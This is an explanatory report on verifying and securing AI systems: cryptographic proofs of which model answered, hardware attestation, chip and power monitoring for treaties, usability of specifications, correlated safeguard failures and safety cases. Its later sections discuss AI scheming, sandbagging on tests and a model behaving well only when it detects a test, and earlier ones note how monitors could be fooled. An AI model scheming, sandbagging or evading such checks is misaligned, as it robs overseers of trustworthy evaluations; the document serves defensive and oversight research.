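Strict isolation has the fewest drawbacks in tests of hacking ability. An agent attacking a simulated company doesn't need the real internet, and no customer is waiting for its work. The main drawback is the effort of building a realistic simulation, which took the institute five months. That effort is small compared with the harm of attacking outside organisations, so developers have little excuse for running such tests on machines connected to the internet.

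Isolation has greater drawbacks when an agent has useful work to do. A programming agent without the internet cannot read current documentation or download a library. A company can provide internal copies, but somebody has to update them and approve additions, and the agent waits in the meantime. The email agent has to communicate with strangers, so disconnecting it would make it useless. Its owner can restrict its credentials and sandbox the program that opens attachments, but cannot isolate the agent completely.

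Protecting the weights mainly makes research harder. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to them, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers who want to examine or retrain a model would have to work through a restricted program instead of handling the files. At Level 5, engineers could not connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault, so some breakdowns would last longer. RAND recommends its Level 5 data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for data-centre standards that companies can update and that interfere as little as possible with productivity.

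Competition discourages developers from isolating their research, because doing so slows them relative to rivals that don't, while much of the benefit goes to the public. The delay would be easier to accept if every leading developer had to meet the same standard.

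## Can outsiders verify what an AI developer is running?

A common security standard for AI developers would need outsiders to check that each developer was meeting it, but outsiders can currently see very little. A customer who pays for a leading model receives only text, which the provider could have produced with a smaller model, less precise weights or a shorter reasoning budget. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that each substitution saves money and that customers cannot detect occasional ones from the answers. An outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the model the public gets. A foreign government knows even less, because it cannot see how many chips a developer is using, or whether those chips are serving customers or training a new model.

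### How to prove which model gave an answer

Suppose a safety institute has tested a model and wants to know whether a hospital's chatbot runs on the same one. The developer will not hand over the weights, but it can give a cryptographic proof:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights. To make one, a program turns each block of weights into a short number called a hash, then hashes those numbers together in pairs until only one is left. Finding a second set of weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
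2. After the model answers a question, the developer records the intermediate numbers in the calculation and commits to those too.
3. A hash of these commitments determines some random numbers, which decide how the calculation will be tested. The developer cannot tailor a false calculation to the test, because changing any number in it changes the test.
4. The developer sends the test results, with evidence that they match both commitments. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check them.

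Random tests work because checking a calculation can take far less computation than repeating it. Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and *X* the rows (4, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has the rows (9, 2) and (7, 6), but a cheating developer claims that the last number is 5. The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and adds three times the first row of the claimed product to five times the second, which gives (62, 31). Combining the rows of *W* in the same way gives (11, 18), and multiplying that by *X* gives (62, 36), which differs from (62, 31) and so shows that the claim is false.

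For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 125 billion multiplications and this check takes 75 million. The checker does not need to see *W*, because the developer can supply the combined row and prove that it fits the commitment. An error gets through only if the random numbers cancel it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that applies related tests to a whole language model, with an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ for each round of the proof.

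A proof system is sound if a developer who used different weights has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes. It is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Sable's proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret set of weights. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models. A developer with secret weights has to mix in random values that hide them.

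### FlashProve

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, an open-source, zero-knowledge system that Anthropic and academic collaborators released on November 2, 2026. They tested it on the same model. The results below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

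| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token |
| Hardware for making proofs | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of memory |
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, then valid for about 16 million requests |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
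| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

A 72-fold overhead rules out proving every answer on a busy service. But the developer makes the proofs afterwards, so an auditor could ask for proofs of a random one in 1,000 stored answers, which would add about 7% to GPU time. If a cheaper model had written 1% of the answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling would probably miss a developer who deceived only one customer in a million.

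FlashProve's proofs also cover less than a customer might assume. By default, Solberg notes, a proof checks only one token, the one the model considers most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, which chatbots normally use to vary their wording, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Solberg is describing a competitor, but Infobae reports that Anthropic's own technical report lists similar limits, including the maximum of 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

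The proof covers a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step, and the two versions sometimes choose different words. On two sets of text, FlashProve's most likely token differed from the ordinary model's in 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. At the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every position if the differences were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider who wanted exact proofs would have to serve the whole-number version to customers.

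The formal verification also does not cover all of the software. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. Customers would normally use a faster C++ verifier. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, but nobody has proved it correct. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs is also unverified. A bug in that program could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could expose the developer's weights.

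Two other designs make different compromises. Sable proves a whole reply, including random sampling and the point where the model stopped, for requests of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens, and the provider must serve a model that computes in whole numbers. Song's design leaves the ordinary floating-point service unchanged and checks random parts of each calculation, allowing for rounding, but its default settings would accept a provider that skipped just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

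### Cheaper methods and whom they rely on

| Method | What the outsider checks | Whom or what the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The answer against a published fingerprint | The cryptography, the verifier program and the source of the fingerprint |
| Hardware attestation | A certificate, signed by the chip, of the code it is running | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the server |
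| Rerunning a sample of answers | Whether the same input gives the same output | Whoever holds the weights and reruns the answers, and whoever keeps the log |
| Counting and locating chips | The chips found against a register | The makers' sales records and the inspectors |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether activity fits the declared work | Whoever built and installed the devices |

Hardware attestation uses the same protected processors that developers use to guard model weights. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that an auditor compares the chip's certificate with the published fingerprint of the code, and that public logs let others check later what ran on a given day. Attestation adds far less overhead than a cryptographic proof and is the furthest along in commercial use. Several smaller providers sell it, and OpenAI said in November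 that it was testing attestation.

Attestation gives little assurance if the approved code is insecure or if someone has extracted the chip's secret key, as the TEE.fail attack did. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions generally do not suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

The same model can give different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to check what a developer is running by rerunning answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that kept only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000 if it added from left to right, but as 1,010 if it added the fours first. GPUs do not always add in the same order, and a tiny difference in a total can change one word of an answer and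 then everything after it.

*TOPLOC* avoids this problem by comparing compact summaries of the model's internal activity, with some tolerance for rounding. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs a copy of the weights, so the method suits an auditor whom the developer trusts with them, not an ordinary customer of a closed model.

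*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of its calculation and then reveals randomly chosen parts. The method cut the time needed to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds on models including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but checking a few parts gives weaker assurance than proving the whole calculation.

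Chip counts and sensors instead show how much computing a developer does and of what kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tracking the owners and locations of randomly sampled chips from manufacture to destruction. A verifier can check a chip's location remotely by timing its signed reply to a request. If the reply arrives within a millisecond of the request, the chip is at most 150 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. None of these methods finds chips that were never registered.

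Under the same proposal, devices inspected by both sides would record random samples of the traffic between chips, and separate sensors would measure the chips' power use. Training and answering customers tend to produce different patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so that they can measure an approved task and later look for activity that doesn't match it. Software has classified such patterns successfully in earlier research, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool it. A state could slow its training to make it resemble ordinary use. This might double the time or the number of chips needed, but a determined government might accept that.

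### Audits and agreements between rivals

In an audit, an evaluator could ask for a proof with each answer to its test questions, then publish the fingerprint that those proofs matched. Customers could check later answers against that fingerprint. The evaluator would never need to see the weights, and customers would not have to rely on the company they were checking for the fingerprint. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same if they agree to test each other's commercial models. The proofs would also show developers if an intruder or employee had replaced a model on their servers. But Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and Ticong reports that FlashProve's public code is labelled an unmaintained research artifact.

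Agreements to slow AI development need stronger checks, because each side gains if it alone continues. Anthropic suggests that provable inference could help regulators confirm that a data centre is answering customers and not training a new model. A proof is not enough by itself. Song explains that a proof from his own system shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which GPU did the work. Inspectors would also have to know the data centre's total capacity. If it can process a billion tokens a day and accounts for all of them, little capacity is left for training, but if it accounts for only half, inspectors need to ask about the rest. Proving every token would take many times the computing power being inspected, so inspectors would have to check a sample.

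Proofs about training are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took about 131 seconds to prove selected steps for a 512-token test on a 13-billion-parameter model, while developers train leading models on trillions of tokens.

Some proposals would limit the hardware directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous inspection at declared computing sites. Inspectors could restrict how fast chips exchange data, because large-scale training usually needs faster connections than answering questions does. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft cites the round-the-clock surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses at nuclear sites. MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction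 by default, wants governments to build this kind of monitoring now so that they can halt development later.

The treaty checks are still mostly proposals and prototypes. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype for rerunning answers despite rounding differences, and Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp discussed early measurements of chips' power use. Participants thought many of the methods were not ready for large-scale use. They also doubted that attestation from inside a data centre would be enough against a state that controlled the building, and thought outside measurements were harder to fake. Sensors are also useful between rivals because a coarse reading of power use reveals few commercial secrets.

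### Does it matter which model ran if nobody knows whether it is safe?

Critics object that these methods verify the wrong thing. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares AI with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The missiles had identical first stages but different neutron emissions. A model's weights give no comparable sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. A model might also behave well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with emissions tests until 2015, and proving that cars on the road ran the same software as those in the laboratory would not have exposed the fraud.

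The reply is that a safety test is worthless to the public if the developer can serve a different model afterwards. This is right, but proving a model's identity complements good tests and does not replace them, and a developer could use a valid proof to make a weak test look more convincing than it is. The objection is weaker against limits on computing power, because large amounts of computing are much easier to detect than bad intentions. A treaty that caps the size of training runs also does not require anyone to predict how a model will behave.

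A more practical difficulty is that safety depends on more than the weights. An evaluator may have tested a model together with hidden instructions, filters and software that limits what it can do. The provider could later turn off everything except the model and still truthfully prove that the approved weights produced the answer. Song's design also commits the provider to its hidden instructions, but leaves separate filters for a later version. Attestation can already cover the surrounding software when it runs on protected hardware, so an auditor may need attestation even where a cryptographic proof covers the weights.

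## Do the three fields work better together?

An auditor who checks a cryptographic proof and also asks for attestation uses each method to cover what the other leaves out. Researchers often claim that HCI, formal verification and security complement each other in the same way. The US National Science Foundation has funded technical security and human factors in one programme since 2007, according to *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0*. But joint funding shows only that funders think these subjects belong together. Better evidence comes from cases where a method from one field fails without help from another.

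### Can people judge a specification?

A proof is only as good as its specification, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out that only the user can say whether the specification is right. Many formal methods researchers assume people can read a specification and see what it allows.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tested this assumption on 62 people. Participants saw the map of a capture-the-flag game and rules for one team's players. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. Each person judged 30 cases.

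On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants preferred an English translation to the formulas themselves, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. People who knew formal methods did slightly better (a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score), but they were just as confident when they were wrong. When the rules allowed a loss, participants missed it more often than they caught it, which is the dangerous kind of error.

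In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked some of 55 participants to draw routes that obeyed the rules before they answered. Drawing roughly doubled the time they took. They scored 66% or 67%, compared with 62% for those who drew nothing, but the difference could be due to chance. Guessing would have scored 50%, because this time there were only two possible answers. Both experiments used an abstract game, and most participants were new to formal logic, so an engineer checking rules for a familiar machine may do better.

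Programmers have similar trouble with specifications written by AI. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a line of code stating what its result must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the wrong ones. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The wrong statement for it required duplicates in some cases, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error.

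Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. Programmers were more confident with an explanation that left out a condition than with no explanation, and less accurate than with a complete one. The statements came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, but any errors newer models still make would not necessarily be easier to see.

### Help with reading specifications

AI can also help to check specifications. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their tool has one model translate the specification into English and a second model compare the translation with the original request. The first model does not see the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to assume that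 the specification describes sorting.

Amster and colleagues scored the tool by averaging the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. The tool scored 88% to 93%, depending on the formal language, while a single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%. But most of the gain came from rejecting fewer good specifications. In Lean, the tool caught 88% of faulty specifications, while a single model given the same list of hints caught 96%. That is a bad tradeoff for safety, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, while a faulty specification can make a proof worthless.

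Other tools give people less to read, or something easier to judge. *Lean Atlas* (2026) picks out the definitions that can change what a theorem means, so a reviewer can read only those and skip the proofs. For example, an AI might try to state in Lean that 3/2 = 1.5. If it doesn't specify that the numbers can be fractions, Lean treats them as whole numbers, and the AI may prove that 3/2 = 1 instead. Better diagrams also help. In *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024), people answered 63% of questions about a formal model correctly with improved diagrams, compared with 48% with an existing tool's diagrams.

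Concrete cases may suit ordinary users best. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) describes a small study in which people set rules for who could see their documents, and software then generated short scenarios to test those rules. One participant had allowed access to "friends", but changed the rule to a list of approved names after reading about a friend of a friend who tried to get in.

As of November 2026, these tools have not replaced expert readers. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that AI agents were good at completing proofs once an expert had specified what the statements should mean. Without that guidance, the agents sometimes changed the meaning or weakened the theorem.

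### Security that people cannot use

Security depended on usable design long before AI agents existed. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) studied PGP 5.0, an email encryption program whose interface was considered good at the time. Twelve experienced email users had 90 minutes to send a secret message to the members of an imaginary political campaign. They had to encrypt it with each recipient's public key, so that only the matching private key could open it.

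Only four participants succeeded, and the errors did not come from a flaw in the cryptography. Seven participants encrypted messages with only their own public keys, so the recipients couldn't read them. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically.

Whitten and Tygar argued that security software needs a stricter standard of usability than other software. People open their email to write to somebody, so they may not notice that they also have keys to manage. A mistake may also be impossible to undo, because nobody can tell whether a stranger has already read an exposed secret. Signal and WhatsApp later avoided most of these problems by managing the keys themselves, but the Signal proof cannot help somebody who sends a message to the wrong person.

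*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown to users of Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, although experts had assumed that people ignore all warnings. They clicked past a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70% of Chrome's, a gap that suggested much depended on the design.

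Google then redesigned the Chrome warning. In a trial with more than 4,000 displays of each version, 31% of users heeded the old warning, 32% a first redesign and 58% the final one, according to slides by Felt. The final version made the safe choice attractive and the risky one unattractive. After its release, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%, according to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*. The team also wanted people to understand the warning but failed to achieve this.

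So good design can make people safer without making them better informed. This works for browsers because the designers know in advance that turning back is nearly always safer. An AI agent's approval screen is harder to design, because most requests are harmless and the designer does not know which ones the owner should refuse. Pushing owners towards "no" would make the agent useless, and pushing them towards "yes" would add to approval fatigue.

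The approval screen also depends on computer security and formal verification. If an intruder can make it show $40 while the agent sends $4,000, reading it carefully will not help the user. A proof could establish that the payment service sends exactly the amount on the screen, provided the operating system keeps other programs from altering the display.

### Do layers of defence fail together?

Suppose the email agent has three safeguards against false invoices: a filter on incoming mail, a rule in the payment service and the owner's approval. Each misses 10% of false invoices. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of false invoices get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%).

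Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses have the same cause. For example, a thief who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox can send an invoice with the right address, a familiar name and a plausible amount. Then just over 5% of false invoices get past all three safeguards, about 50 times more than before. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that. Even if only one miss in 100 had a shared cause, the total would be about 0.2%, twice the figure for independent safeguards.

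Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides some evidence that safeguards in AI systems can fail for the same reasons. An automatic check and a person judged the same dangerous commands, and people refused 13.6% of them overall. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed, but they caught only six. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, so some commands were probably hard for both to detect.

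Methods that work in very different ways may share fewer failures. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes two checks of the formal Lean specifications for 300 programming problems. A researcher read every specification, and the team also tried to prove theorems about them. Of the 14 specification errors found, the reader alone caught nine, the proof attempts alone caught two, and both caught three. For each of the nine errors that only the reader caught, the team had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. The numbers are small, and nobody knows how many errors both methods missed, but this is direct evidence that human review and proof can complement each other.

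Designers can also reduce shared causes of failure by controlling what information each safeguard receives. When Amster and colleagues gave the translating model the original request, their tool's score fell by 0.8 to 3 points, presumably because the model repeated the request instead of describing the specification.

However, some causes of failure affect every safeguard. If the owner forgets that a supplier can change its bank account, the proof, the monitor and the approval screen may all rely on the same incomplete rule.

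### The safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to bring different kinds of evidence together. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A claim about the whole system rests on narrower ones. For the email agent, the main claim might be that strangers cannot take the owner's money, and part of the case might look like this:

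| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service sends nothing without approval | A checked proof | Another route to the bank account |
| A stranger cannot forge an approval | Adaptive attacks by outside testers | Attackers with more time or skill |
| The owner notices wrong payments | An experiment with fake requests during normal use | Far more requests than in the experiment |

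Lee and colleagues explain why the traditional method does not transfer easily to AI. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification and can list the ways its parts fail. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed right answer to test it against. They may then argue only that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even if nobody ever showed that those were safe.

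### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how it is monitored) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

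*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, but they also found serious gaps. The safety case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, such as losses above $1 billion. It also leaves unclear whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory, and whether internal use means use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

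The reviewers' strongest objection was to the first step. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need similar skill. But in July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error in new code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, but if an obvious mistake can get past ordinary checks, sabotage might too.

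On the second step, the reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They added that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The review did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or written it purely as research. They also could not assess the remaining risk, because unresolved objections to the argument left the case incomplete. They judged the case partly by Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create. Some of their complaints about format may matter less to people who use other methods, but the missing definitions would be a problem under any method.

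Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who include two of the reviewers, have since warned in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company really understands. They propose that whoever approves a system should first show they can explain the case, predict what would follow from it and challenge it. They tried the method on two scenarios and devised tests for decision-makers, but have not yet given those tests to anyone. The experiments on specifications suggest such tests are needed, because people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood.

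### Do the standards of evidence fit together?

A sceptic could argue that a safety case merely collects incompatible evidence in one document. No accepted method combines a proof, an experiment on people and an attack test into a single probability of harm. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case declined to give numerical scores even for its tests, partly because the pieces of evidence were "overlapping and non-independent".

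Researchers in the three fields also disagree about which claims need evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. None had tested this on anyone except its own authors. An HCI researcher would consider the main claim unsupported, but many verification researchers evidently thought it too obvious to test.

Defenders can answer that engineers combined proofs, test results and other evidence in safety cases long before AI, and that each claim needs only the kind of evidence that suits it. A safety case is useful even without a final number, because it shows which claims the conclusion depends on. For instance, a perfect proof about the payment service will not protect the money if the owner approves every request. This answer is convincing as long as nobody treats a safety case as a measurement of risk.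 The review of Google DeepMind's case also suggests that the links between pieces of evidence need as much scrutiny as the evidence itself.

The parts of a case also go out of date at different speeds. As Lee and colleagues note, a supplier may update a language model outside the system owner's control. The proof about the payment service would still hold after such an update, because it relies on no assumptions about the model. The results of the attack tests might not hold, since a new model could follow hidden instructions that the old one ignored. The experiment on the owner would also need repeating if the new model wrote more persuasive requests.
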